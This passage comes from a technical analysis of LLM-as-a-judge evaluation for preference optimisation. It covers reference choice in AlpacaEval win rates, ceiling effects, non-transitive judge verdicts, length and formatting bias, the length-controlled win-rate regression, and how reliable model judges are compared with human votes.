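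The reference can change a score greatly. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the model DMAPO starts from, has a raw win rate of 14.7% on the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard. Yao and colleagues measured 96.0% for the same model against text-davinci-003.

Scores against one reference can't simply be converted into scores against the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one policy's scores against both references determine the odds that one reference beats the other. Mistral's scores imply that GPT-4 Turbo beats text-davinci-003 with odds of about 139 to 1, but those of the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, 26.5% on the first version of AlpacaEval and 2.6% on the second, imply odds of about 14 to 1. This disagreement isn't surprising, because the judges and scoring rules behind these figures differ.

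### The starting model as the reference

Using the starting model as the reference shows directly whether training helped. *MixDPO*, which replaces DPO's fixed $\beta$ with a distribution of values, compares its policies with a supervised model trained on the same data. On the Community Alignment dataset, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model won 35.9% of these comparisons after ordinary DPO and 47.6% after one version of MixDPO. MixDPO's score is almost 12 points higher, but both are below 50%, so the supervised model was still at least as good as either policy.

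The disadvantage is that such scores can't be compared across starting models, as Najafi and Fyshe warn. PEPO's win rates were 76.1% for a Llama policy and 87.2% for a Mistral policy, but each policy competed against its own starting model, and a weaker starting model is easier to beat. The higher win rate therefore doesn't show that the Mistral policy is better.

### The ceiling

A weak reference also makes it harder to tell good policies apart. Let $q$ be the policy's lead over the reference in Bradley-Terry strength, so that its win rate is $W=\sigma(q)$. A small gain in quality $\delta$ then changes the win rate by about

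$$\delta\,\frac{dW}{dq}=\delta\,W(1-W).$$

At 50%, $W(1-W)$ is 0.25. At 96% it is 0.0384, so the same improvement moves the win rate about 6.5 times less.

The sampling error shrinks as well, but more slowly. With $n$ win-or-lose verdicts, the ratio of signal to noise is

$$\frac{\delta\,W(1-W)}{\sqrt{W(1-W)/n}}=\delta\sqrt{n\,W(1-W)}.$$

This ratio is about 2.5 times lower at a win rate of 96% than at 50%, so making up the difference would take 6.5 times as many prompts. The table gives the figures for an improvement of $\delta=0.1$, which would raise a win rate of 50% to 52.5%.

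| Win rate | Change in points | Standard error, 805 prompts | Signal to noise | Prompts needed to match 805 at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 805 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1,260 |
| 14.7% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1,600 |
| 96% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 5,240 |

These figures assume the same gap in quality on every prompt. In practice the gap varies, and a policy that averages 50% may win almost always on some prompts and almost never on others, which makes that score less sensitive too. The factor of 6.5 is therefore only a rough guide.

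DMAPO's evaluation left little room for improvement. Before training, the Mistral model already won 773 of the 805 comparisons, tied 2 and lost 30, so no method could have added more than 4 points. Any difference between methods had to come from a few dozen prompts on which a fairly good model had lost to a much older one. Such a score mainly measures how rarely a policy makes a bad mistake, and it can hardly reflect improvements to answers that were already winning.

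A small difference in win rate near 100% can also be a large improvement. DMAPO raised the raw win rate from 96.0% to 98.0%, halving the number of losses to 15. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that increase is as large as one from 50% to 67%.

Yao and colleagues also compared DMAPO directly with three of the other methods, so we can check those results against what the scores against text-davinci-003 predict. DMAPO scored 98.0% and SimPO 95.5%, a difference in strength that implies DMAPO should win about 70% of direct comparisons with SimPO. The table uses GPT-4o's verdicts and counts ties as half a win.

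| Opponent | Its win rate against text-davinci-003 | Predicted win rate for DMAPO | Observed, 129 prompts | Observed, 200 other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 95.5% | 70% | 62% | 62% |
| REINFORCE++ | 96.1% | 67% | 66% | 64% |
| ORPO | 96.3% | 65% | 64% | 63% |

The predictions are in the right direction but very uncertain. If the two scores have independent errors, the 95% interval for the prediction against SimPO runs from about 56% to 81%. The direct test gives a narrower interval, 54% to 69%, from only 129 head-to-head comparisons. The prediction is less precise despite using 805 prompts because its scores are near the ceiling.

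The weakest opponent also differs between the two methods. Of the three opponents, SimPO does worst against text-davinci-003 but best against DMAPO. Neither test is precise enough to separate the three, so this difference is probably due to chance.

Win rates are also compressed at the bottom of the scale. Before preference training, the Tulu 3 model that Qi and colleagues used had a length-controlled win rate of 2.6% against GPT-4 Turbo. At that level, a win rate is about ten times less sensitive than at 50%. GPT-4 Turbo is therefore too strong a reference for some small models, and text-davinci-003 is too weak for most current ones.

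Compression can also change which setting shows the larger gain. PEPO beat $\chi^2$PO, another variant of DPO designed to prevent over-optimisation, by 5.4 points on Llama (76.1% against 70.7%) and 4.4 points on Mistral (87.2% against 82.8%). On the Bradley-Terry scale, however, the lead is larger on Mistral (0.35) than on Llama (0.28).

### When the judge's preferences form a circle

Comparing two policies through a shared reference assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. But even a careful judge might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for completeness. With C as the reference, B would then have the higher win rate, even though the judge prefers A when comparing A and B directly.

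Xu and colleagues tested how often a judge's verdicts contradict each other on AlpacaEval's prompts. They had GPT-4 Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo compare the saved answers of 20 models. They ran each judge on every pair of answers twice in each order, then averaged the four probabilities that a given model's answer was better. An average between 0.475 and 0.525 counted as a tie. For each set of three models, they counted the prompts on which the three verdicts did not fit any ranking. The count includes cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as well as milder contradictions, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C.

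The four sets of three models were chosen by their win rates on the leaderboard. The last two columns repeat the count but treat only an exact 0.5 as a tie, so most of the remaining cases are ones where model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

| Models (win rate on the leaderboard) | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, no tie range | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no tie range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral-7B (14.7%) | 3.98% | 21.37% | 0.25% | 1.12% |
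| GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%) | 5.96% | 22.48% | 1.24% | 0.25% |
| Yi-34B (29.7%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral-7B (14.7%) | 3.98% | 22.86% | 0.99% | 1.86% |
| Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%), GPT-4-0314 (22.1%) | 8.45% | 20.87% | 2.86% | 1.99% |

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 3.98% to 8.45% of prompts produced contradictory verdicts across these four examples, and the rate was highest when all three models were similar in quality. When Xu and colleagues repeated the count for every possible set of three among the 20 models, contradictions were again most common where the gaps in quality were smallest.

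Random errors by the judge explain much of this. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and the judge's errors are independent. If it picks the better answer with probability 0.9 for each neighbouring pair and 0.98 for A against C, its three verdicts form a circle 2.6% of the time. If the answers are so close in quality that all three probabilities are 0.6, this rises to 24%, almost the 25% that coin flips would give.

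Position bias adds to the problem. For the set of three similar models, GPT-4 Turbo changed its preference between any given pair on about 40% of the prompts when the answers swapped places. On 217 of the 805 prompts, it kept all three preferences regardless of order. Only one of those prompts had contradictory verdicts, compared with 67 of the other 588. At least for these models, there is little evidence for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that contradictions come from the judge's reasoning as well as from position bias.

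A judge can also be consistent without judging well. For example, a judge that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly transitive. Without the tie range, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced few circular preferences, although position bias affected more than 96% of the prompts. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases decided the verdicts once they had averaged out the order of the answers.

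Contradictions are most common when the models are about equally good, as policies trained from one starting model on different subsets of the same data are likely to be. GPT-4 Turbo is usually a much stronger reference than either policy, as in the second row of the table, whereas the starting model can be close to both, as in the last row. Using the starting model as the reference avoids the ceiling but brings more contradictory verdicts. However, the models in the last row come from three different developers. Policies that share a starting model might have fewer conflicting strengths and more near-ties, and Xu and colleagues did not test them.

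### Does the reference change the ranking?

Xu and colleagues tested whether a few contradictory prompts still matter when a benchmark averages over 805 prompts. They used each of the 20 models in turn as the reference and ranked all the models by win rate. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models kept their rank between any two rankings.

These figures show that exact ranks change easily, but counting every change in rank is a strict test. A tiny change can swap two nearly tied models, changing both their ranks. The figures don't show how often a clear lead turned into a clear loss.

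More reassuringly, the overall win rates in the same experiment did not form a circle for any of the 1,140 possible sets of three among the 20 models. The researchers found a circle only when they cut the procedure to a single verdict per prompt, with the answers in random order. Qwen1.5-72B then beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. AlpacaEval's standard procedure also uses one verdict per prompt, so it is closer to this reduced version than to the full procedure.

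Milder inconsistencies remained even with four verdicts per prompt. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would win 68% against Claude 3 Opus. It actually won 72%, and this four-point difference is about the size of BeeS's raw lead over the full set.

Xu and colleagues attribute the changes in ranking to non-transitive judgements, but averaging over prompts can cause them too. Suppose policy A's answers have a quality of 9 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half, while policy B's always have a quality of 6, and the judge always picks the better answer. Against a reference with a quality of 5, A wins 50% of the time and B wins 100%. Against a reference with a quality of 7, A still wins 50% but B never wins. The ranking reverses even though the judge's verdicts are consistent, because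 a weak reference favours policies that avoid bad answers, while a strong one favours policies that sometimes write excellent ones.

This matters for data selection because a rule can change how much a policy's answers vary as well as their average quality. A rule that removes mislabelled pairs might mainly prevent bad answers, and would then look better against text-davinci-003 than against GPT-4 Turbo.

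### Head-to-head tests, several references and tournaments

The most direct remedy is to leave out the reference and have the judge compare the two policies' answers with each other. This avoids the ceiling, because similar policies score near 50% against each other. If the policies' scores against a shared reference have a correlation of 0.5, the signal-to-noise table above implies that a head-to-head test with 805 prompts is as informative as a test with about 1,260 prompts against a reference that both policies beat 20% of the time, or about 5,240 against one they beat 96% of the time. The head-to-head test also needs only one comparison per prompt instead of two.

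A head-to-head result applies only to the two policies tested, can't be compared with results in other papers, and wouldn't show if both policies were worse than the starting model. Judging each pair of answers in both orders is essential because GPT-4 Turbo often changed its preference between similar answers.

Using several references shows whether a strategy's lead depends on one of them. The references should differ clearly in strength, for example the starting model and a much stronger one, because two similar references may favour the same policy for the same reason. If a strategy leads against the weak reference but trails against the strong one, it may have made the answers more consistent in quality rather than better.

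In a round-robin tournament, every model is compared with every other, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the results into a single rating for each. Xu and colleagues found that this brings the ranking of their 20 models slightly closer to Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. With length-controlled scores, Kendall's correlation, which measures how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. This means that the rankings agreed on 177 of the 190 pairs, up from 173. Without length control, the number rose from 155 to 160.

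A full round-robin of $m$ models needs $m(m-1)/2$ pairings, so Xu and colleagues propose a version called SWIM that needs fewer. A new model first meets a random opponent, and the program estimates its strength. It then meets whichever remaining opponent is closest in strength to that estimate, and the program updates the estimate after each match. Placing a new model among $m$ ranked models takes about $\log_2 m$ matches. For 20 models, SWIM needs 65 pairings instead of 190, and its ranking agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the full round-robin's did.

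Most selection studies can afford even the full tournament, in which every policy is compared with every other. AlpacaEval puts the cost of judging 805 prompts at under $10, so judging a pair of policies in both orders costs under $20. Five policies, including one trained on a random subset, form ten pairs, so their tournament would cost under $200.

| Design | Pairings | Cost at most | Question it answers |
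|---|---|---|---|
| One standard reference | 5 | $100 | How do the policies compare with published scores from the same set-up? |
| Each policy against the random baseline | 4 | $80 | Does selecting pairs beat drawing them at random? |
| Three references | 15 | $300 | Does the ranking depend on the reference? |
| Round-robin | 10 | $200 | Which of these policies does the judge prefer overall? |

With three seeds per strategy there are 15 policies, and a round-robin takes 105 pairings and costs up to $2,100. Most of those pairings don't test whether selection beats random sampling. Comparing each selected run with one run of the random baseline takes 12 pairings and costs at most $240. Also, if preferences aren't fully transitive, a policy's rating in a round-robin depends on which other policies take part, so adding three near-copies of one competitor can change the order of the rest.

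A head-to-head test could also check the results for BeeS. With the Base model on UltraFeedback, BeeS had a raw win rate of 19.1% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 15.3% for the full set. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, BeeS should win about 57% of direct comparisons with the full-set policy. With 805 prompts, that would be 3.8 standard errors above 50%, whereas the gap between the two published scores is about 2.8 standard errors. A result near 50% would mean that the lead depends on comparing both policies with GPT-4 Turbo.

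## How do length and style distort the win rate?

A model's win rate can depend heavily on how long its answers are. Dubois and colleagues showed this in 2024 with GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote AlpacaEval 2's reference responses and therefore scores 50% against itself. On the same prompts, its win rate fell to 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

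People also tend to prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval's developers at first left length uncontrolled because the human annotators in their data had similar biases. They changed their minds because the public leaderboard let model builders exploit the judge's preference for length to a degree that would probably not have worked on people.

### How selected pairs can teach length

A selection strategy can unintentionally raise the win rate by making the policy's answers longer. If the strategy keeps more pairs in which the chosen response is longer, DPO makes long answers more probable, and a judge that favours long answers then picks the policy's answers more often.

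Keeping only a small share of the pairs amplifies even a modest bias in the scores. Suppose the chosen response is longer in 60% of a dataset's pairs and shorter in the rest. Suppose also that a reward model's margins are normally distributed in each group, with a mean one standard deviation higher when the chosen response is longer. The chosen response is then longer in 78% of the pairs kept if we keep the half with the widest margins, and in 91% if we keep only the top 10%.

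Implicit margins are also biased by length, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. If DPO has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 400-token response gets an implicit reward of 4 (leaving out $\beta$) and a 200-token response gets 2. If DPO has lowered them by the same amount, the shorter response gets the higher reward. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the model used to compute the margins.

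The choice of responses in preference data can change the length of a policy's answers. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on four datasets built from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The policy's answers became 158 characters shorter on average after training on other models' responses, and 341 characters longer after training on pairs of its own answers. They became 597 characters longer when GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses, and 966 characters longer when GPT-4 Turbo produced the chosen responses by revising the policy's own answers.

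Few selection studies report the length of the pairs they keep. Qi and colleagues do so for the Skywork dataset, from which they keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins. The chosen responses in these pairs average 2,198 tokens, compared with 2,057 in the full dataset, and the rejected ones average 2,506, compared with 2,337. Both are about 7% longer, but the rejected responses are still longer than the chosen ones on average, so the selected pairs don't show a simple preference for longer responses.

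They also trained a reward model on the longest 10% of pairs. Its accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 71.9% for random pairs and 75.9% for pairs chosen by their own rule, so length accounts for about a quarter of the rule's advantage over random selection. However, this test did not involve a policy or a win rate. On UltraFeedback, their policy beat the full-set policy by 2.7 points of raw win rate but had nearly the same LC win rate, which suggests that their policy wrote longer answers.

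Average lengths can also hide how often the chosen response is the shorter one. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, counted this in about 155,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena. They used three methods to estimate how much each pair would help a reward model on science, mathematics and coding questions, and kept the top 10% from each method. The chosen response was shorter in 80.6% of the pairs kept by TracIn, 57.2% of those kept by influence functions and 45.3% of those kept by TRAK, compared with 39.9% of random pairs. Selection can therefore favour short answers as well as long ones. When they kept 90% of the pairs, all the shares were within two percentage points of the full pool's.

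Reward models trained on these small subsets did badly on held-out data, but length is unlikely to be the main reason. The subset from influence functions produced a slightly higher test loss than the one from TracIn, although its lengths were much less skewed.

Reward models don't always have a strong preference for length. *PIKA* (2025) examines 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each and finds that the chosen responses were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The reward model picked the longest candidate for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected from random picking. The paper concludes that length was not the dominant factor, which seems right.

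### Correcting for length during selection

The simplest correction is to discard pairs whose responses differ greatly in length. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recipe that drops pairs in which one response has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This limits the size of the difference but not its direction, so the chosen response could still be 40% longer in every remaining pair.

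Removing all the pairs with a longer chosen response would discard useful data. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) splits UltraFeedback into "long" and "short" subsets by the difference in length between the responses. Training on each subset gave different results, and training on the mixture gave the best average benchmark score.

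Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, build the correction into the selection rule. Each pair in their data has a label for one criterion, such as truthfulness or helpfulness. A small reward model learns all the criteria, and the rule keeps pairs on which the other criteria agree with the label. To reduce length bias, they balance the reward model's training pairs by length and add a penalty $\rho$ to its loss:

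$$-\log\sigma\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-\rho\left(|y_w|-|y_l|\right)\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the length of a response. They then subtract the same penalty from the margins that they use for selection.

The penalty seems to help. With Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, the policy's raw win rate was 11.7% without the penalty and 13.8% with the adopted setting. With Llama-3.1-8B on the smaller HelpSteer dataset, the figures were 6.9% and 7.6%. On both datasets, all seven penalty settings tested beat no penalty, although the seven comparisons share a single run without it.

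The penalty probably matters only because it makes the model start with a preference for short answers, which a single epoch of training does not fully undo. If we define $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\rho|y|$, the loss and the margin are exactly those of an ordinary reward model $r'$, so a sufficiently flexible model would learn the same $r'$ whatever the value of $\rho$.

### The length-controlled win rate

The alternative is to correct for length at evaluation, as the LC win rate does. Dubois and colleagues obtain it from a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each prompt:

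$$\hat p(x)=\sigma\left(\theta+\phi\tanh\left(\frac{|y|-|y^{\text{ref}}|}{s}\right)+\psi\gamma_x\right).$$

The first term, $\theta$, measures how good the policy is compared with the source of the reference responses. The second term accounts for length, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. Because tanh levels off at 1 and −1, going from 2,000 to 3,000 extra characters matters less than going from 0 to 1,000. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ measures how difficult instruction $x$ is for the source of the reference responses, and $\psi$ measures how strongly the policy's results depend on that difficulty.

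The fit has two stages because all models share the difficulties $\gamma_x$:

1. Fit one regression to all the models on the leaderboard, with $\psi$ fixed at 1, and keep only the 805 values of $\gamma_x$.
2. For each policy, hold these values fixed and find the $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ that best predict the judge's preferences on its own answers.

The second stage estimates only three numbers from 805 comparisons. It uses five-fold cross-validation and a penalty on large coefficients to limit overfitting. Because each policy is fitted separately, adding a new one to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores.

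To get the LC win rate, the software sets the length term to zero, recomputes the prediction for every instruction and averages the predictions. A model still scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models still turns a win rate of x% into (100 − x)%.

Here is an example with invented coefficients $\theta=-1$, $\phi=0.8$ and $\psi=1$, a standard deviation of 500 characters, and three prompts:

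| Prompt | $\gamma_x$ | Extra characters | Length term | Prediction | Prediction without length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 500 | 0.61 | 52.7% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.77 | 44.3% | 26.9% |
| 3 | −0.5 | −250 | −0.37 | 13.4% | 18.2% |
| **Average** | | | | **36.8%** | **27.6%** |

The policy loses nine points because most of its answers are longer than the reference responses. A second policy with $\theta=-0.8$, whose answers are exactly as long as the reference responses, would score 31.7% with or without the adjustment. It would therefore have a lower raw win rate than the first policy but a higher LC win rate.

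### What the adjustment changes

With the adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's scores range only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The table shows how six models' win rates changed when the models were asked for detailed rather than concise answers.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Change in points | LC win rate, concise to detailed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 to 51.6 | 9.7 |
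| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 to 23.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 9.4 to 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 to 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 to 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 to 22.0 | 6.2 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0 to 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 to 6.8 | 2.3 |

The adjustment works less well for most of the other models than for GPT-4 Turbo. It removes almost all of the variation for Mixtral, but GPT-4-0613 and Claude 2.1 still vary by 12 points, down from 14 and 15. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca, the range in points is wider after the adjustment. Dubois and colleagues report that the spread relative to the average score fell from 25% to 10%, which is a fairer summary for models with low win rates. But studies of selection strategies compare points, and 12 points is far more than BeeS's lead of 1.4 to 4.1 LC points over the full set.

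The remaining variation isn't necessarily an error, because a model that shortens its answers may leave out something useful, and a good metric should then score it lower.

The adjustment also raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The evidence for an improvement is only moderate (bootstrap p = 0.07). The 38 models also differ much more from one another than policies trained on different subsets of the same data do, so the result doesn't show that LC win rates can rank such policies reliably.

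GPT-4-0613's win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it gained 20 places. Its answers averaged 1,140 characters, against 2,049 for the reference responses. A Mistral model from Snorkel, tuned with DPO on PairRM's preferences, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. Its answers averaged 2,616 characters. The largest drops in rank were among open models that had gone through preference training, which is consistent with their having learned to exploit the judge's preference for length.

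The choice between raw and LC win rates can also reverse the order of selection strategies. Zhang and colleagues compared several rules that each kept 30% of UltraFeedback for training Llama-3.1-8B. A filter based on a single reward model scored 19.6% raw and 23.3% LC. A version of their own rule that used the dataset's existing ratings scored 18.9% raw and 25.4% LC. The filter is ahead on raw win rate and behind on LC win rate, although both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

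Another way to control for length is to choose reference responses similar in length to the policy's answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) does this with a benchmark called AdapAlpaca. On the standard benchmark, DPO raised the win rates of three Tülu 2 models by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points. With references of matched length, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. Length therefore explains roughly a sixth to a third of DPO's gain. This method compares real answers and needs no regression, but it requires reference responses of different lengths.

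### When nearly every answer is longer

The regression can separate $\theta$ from $\phi$ only if the policy writes some answers longer than the reference response and some about as long or shorter. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this condition, which statisticians call positivity.

If a policy's answers are on average 2,000 characters longer than the reference responses, with a standard deviation of 500, the tanh is between 0.96 and 1 for nearly all prompts, so the data determine little more than the sum $\theta+\phi$. If that sum is 0, the policy could be as good as the reference model ($\theta=0$, $\phi=0$) or worse but helped by length ($\theta=-1$, $\phi=1$). Both explanations fit the verdicts almost equally well, but on a prompt of average difficulty ($\gamma_x=0$), the first gives an LC win rate of 50% and the second gives 27%.

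A safeguard in the regression favours the first explanation. Dubois and colleagues worried that someone could cut a policy's answers to a few characters except where they were much better than the reference response and about as long. The regression would then attribute the losses to length. When they tried this on GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the LC win rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty on large values of $\phi$, which reduced the LC win rate to 12.2%. If a policy's answers are always long, the same penalty favours attributing its wins to quality instead of length.

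D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect this happened in one of their runs. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on responses written by GPT-4 Turbo, and its answers grew by 1,883 characters on average. In the runs of Deng and colleagues, the untuned model had nearly equal LC and raw win rates, which suggests that its answers were about as long as the reference responses. If so, fine-tuning almost doubled their length. The fine-tuned model's LC win rate rose by 7.0 points, the second-largest gain among 20 combinations of data and training method. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark whose questions have known answers, it gained only 2.5 points at its best checkpoint. The model that improved most on MixEval-Hard gained 7.7 points there but only 5.1 points in LC win rate.

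Length may not be the whole explanation. GPT-4 Turbo is also AlpacaEval's default judge, so a policy trained to imitate it could have benefited from a similar style. That explains one of the other runs less well. Its answers grew by about 10,000 characters and its LC win rate still rose by 1.9 points, while its best score on the same version of MixEval-Hard was 6.5 points below the starting model's. The length adjustment does sometimes penalize extreme length, however. Another policy's answers grew by more than 12,000 characters, and its LC win rate fell by 22 points.

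Counting the prompts on which the policy's answer is shorter than the reference response would show whether the condition holds. If there are very few such prompts, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting the policy for shorter answers. This changes the policy's behaviour and may make its answers worse, but it replaces an extrapolation with data.

### Length that makes an answer better

The LC win rate treats every effect of length as a distortion, but extra length can make a response better, as when a recipe includes the oven temperature. If a policy tends to beat the reference response on the prompts where it adds such details, $\phi$ will be positive, and setting the length term to zero removes some of the credit for them.

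*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports that after supervised fine-tuning and DPO on curated data, a model's answers averaged 335 words, compared with 152 for the baseline, and were longer on 89% of 150 prompts. It argues that the extra length may partly be an intended result of the training. The correlation between extra length and winning was only 0.245, but this doesn't settle how much length contributed, because the correlation across prompts would miss most of the effect if almost every answer gained a similar advantage from being longer.

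In the same study, a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning wrote answers of about the same average length as the one that also had DPO, so average length can't explain the difference in their results. Researchers could also control for length when comparing selection strategies by drawing a random baseline with the same distribution of length differences as the selected subset. If the selected pairs still produce a better policy, the advantage comes from something other than the length of the training responses.

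### Lists, formatting and tone

The LC win rate adjusts only for length. A constant answer unrelated to the prompts once reached an LC win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.

Lists are a more ordinary example. Dubois and colleagues mention them as a known bias of model judges and note that the regression could include other features besides length. For lists, one would add a term such as

$$\chi\,(\ell-\ell^{\text{ref}}),$$

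where $\ell$ is 1 if the policy's answer contains a list and 0 if not, $\ell^{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the reference response, and $\chi$ is a coefficient to be estimated. Setting this term to zero along with the length term gives a win rate controlled for both. Arena-Hard's optional style terms work in a similar way.

Even a small effect of style could matter for selection. Suppose a list raises the log-odds of winning by 0.3 and the reference responses contain no lists. A policy with an LC win rate of 20% would reach about 25% by putting a list in every answer, even if the length and content stayed the same. That gain is larger than BeeS's best LC lead over the full set. A reward model that scores lists higher could produce such a policy by giving wide margins to pairs in which only the chosen response has one. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues report an AlpacaEval 2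 score adjusted for formatting, so their results can't rule this out.

Style control has the same weaknesses as length control. If a policy uses a list in every answer, the regression can't estimate the effect of lists because it has no answers without them for comparison. Lists also tend to make answers longer, so a regression that controls only for length will attribute part of their effect to length. Some lists are useful, such as numbered steps in a set of instructions. Tone is harder to control for, because a program can count headings and bullet points but needs another model to measure how confident or friendly an answer sounds.

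A more direct test for formatting is to remove the headings, bold type and bullet points from both answers and have the judge compare them again. If one strategy's lead over another largely disappears, that lead depended on formatting.

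## How far can the judge be trusted?

Dubois and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena over 38 models, which is the main evidence for AlpacaEval's judge. The correlation shows that GPT-4 Turbo can tell a weak model from a strong one, but it gives almost no evidence on whether the judge can rank policies as close in quality as those in a selection study.

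The formula makes this clear. If $d$ is the difference between a model's ranks in the two lists, then over $n$ models

$$\text{rank correlation}=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Suppose the judge sorted the 38 models correctly into nine groups of four and a final pair, but reversed the order within each one. Each group of four would add 20 to the sum of squared rank differences and the pair would add 2, for a total of 182. The correlation would still be 0.98, although the judge would have the wrong order for any two models in the same group. GPT-4 Turbo surely did better than that, but the correlation alone doesn't rule out such errors.

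The voters aren't a perfect standard either. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" because voters may pay more attention to surface features than to qualities that are hard to check, such as factual accuracy.

### Do people agree on close pairs?

In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one model on answers from different sources. Three trained annotators compared the copies' answers to 100 AlpacaEval prompts and agreed with each other 78.6% of the time on average. Agreement figures like this are rare for models that share a starting model.

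Suppose each annotator independently has probability $a$ of picking the answer that most people would prefer, and ties don't occur. Two annotators then agree with probability $a^2+(1-a)^2$, which equals 0.786 when $a$ is about 0.88. Even a judge that always picked the majority's preferred answer would match a single annotator on only about 88% of prompts.

Agreement may be even lower in a study of selection strategies, because policies trained on subsets of one dataset probably write more similar answers than the copies in this experiment did. Those copies imitated three different models, and a small classifier could tell which copy had written an answer 82% of the time.

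### Errors that shrink a gap and errors that reverse it

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a simple model of a judge's mistakes. It treats human preference as the truth. Let $\theta$ be the policy's true win rate, $q_1$ the probability that the judge is right when people prefer the policy's answer, and $q_0$ the probability that it is right when they prefer the other answer. The expected measured win rate is

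$$p=(q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta+(1-q_0).$$

If the judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, this becomes $p=0.6\,\theta+0.2$. True win rates of 50% and 55% then become measured win rates of 50% and 53%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3, but the better policy still ranks higher.

The judge's errors shrink the gap between the two policies but not the sampling error, so the gap is harder to detect. With 805 prompts and a correlation of 0.5 between the policies' scores, a difference between win rates near 50% has to exceed about 3.5 points to be significant. A 5-point gap would therefore no longer be significant if the judge's errors reduced it to 3 points. Compensating for this judge's errors takes about 2.8 times as many prompts.

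Errors that differ between policies are worse. Suppose the first policy has learned a style that the judge likes, so that the judge wrongly credits it with a win in 35% of its losses instead of 20%. Its measured win rate is then

$$0.8\times0.50+0.35\times0.50=57.5\%,$$

and it overtakes the second policy's 53%. Adding prompts doesn't help, because it only makes the wrong order look more certain.

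A much smaller difference in errors would hide the true gap, since the two policies would tie if the judge wrongly counted 26% of the first policy's losses as wins. BeeS leads the full set by 1.4 to 4.1 points of length-controlled win rate, and its policies lose most of their comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. If the measured win rates are about right, the judge could produce the whole lead by wrongly counting an extra 2% to 6% of BeeS's losses as wins.

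Such reversals happen with real judges. Lee and colleagues used Chatbot Arena votes on six older models, whose win rates by human vote were 85.0%, 78.6%, 62.1%, 35.8%, 30.0% and 20.9%. They ranked the models 100 times, each time using a judge's verdicts on a random 90% of the comparisons. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the ranking differed from the human ranking every time. The average Kendall correlation between the two was 0.867, which corresponds to one reversed pair out of 15, so the judge evidently swapped two neighbouring models in every split.

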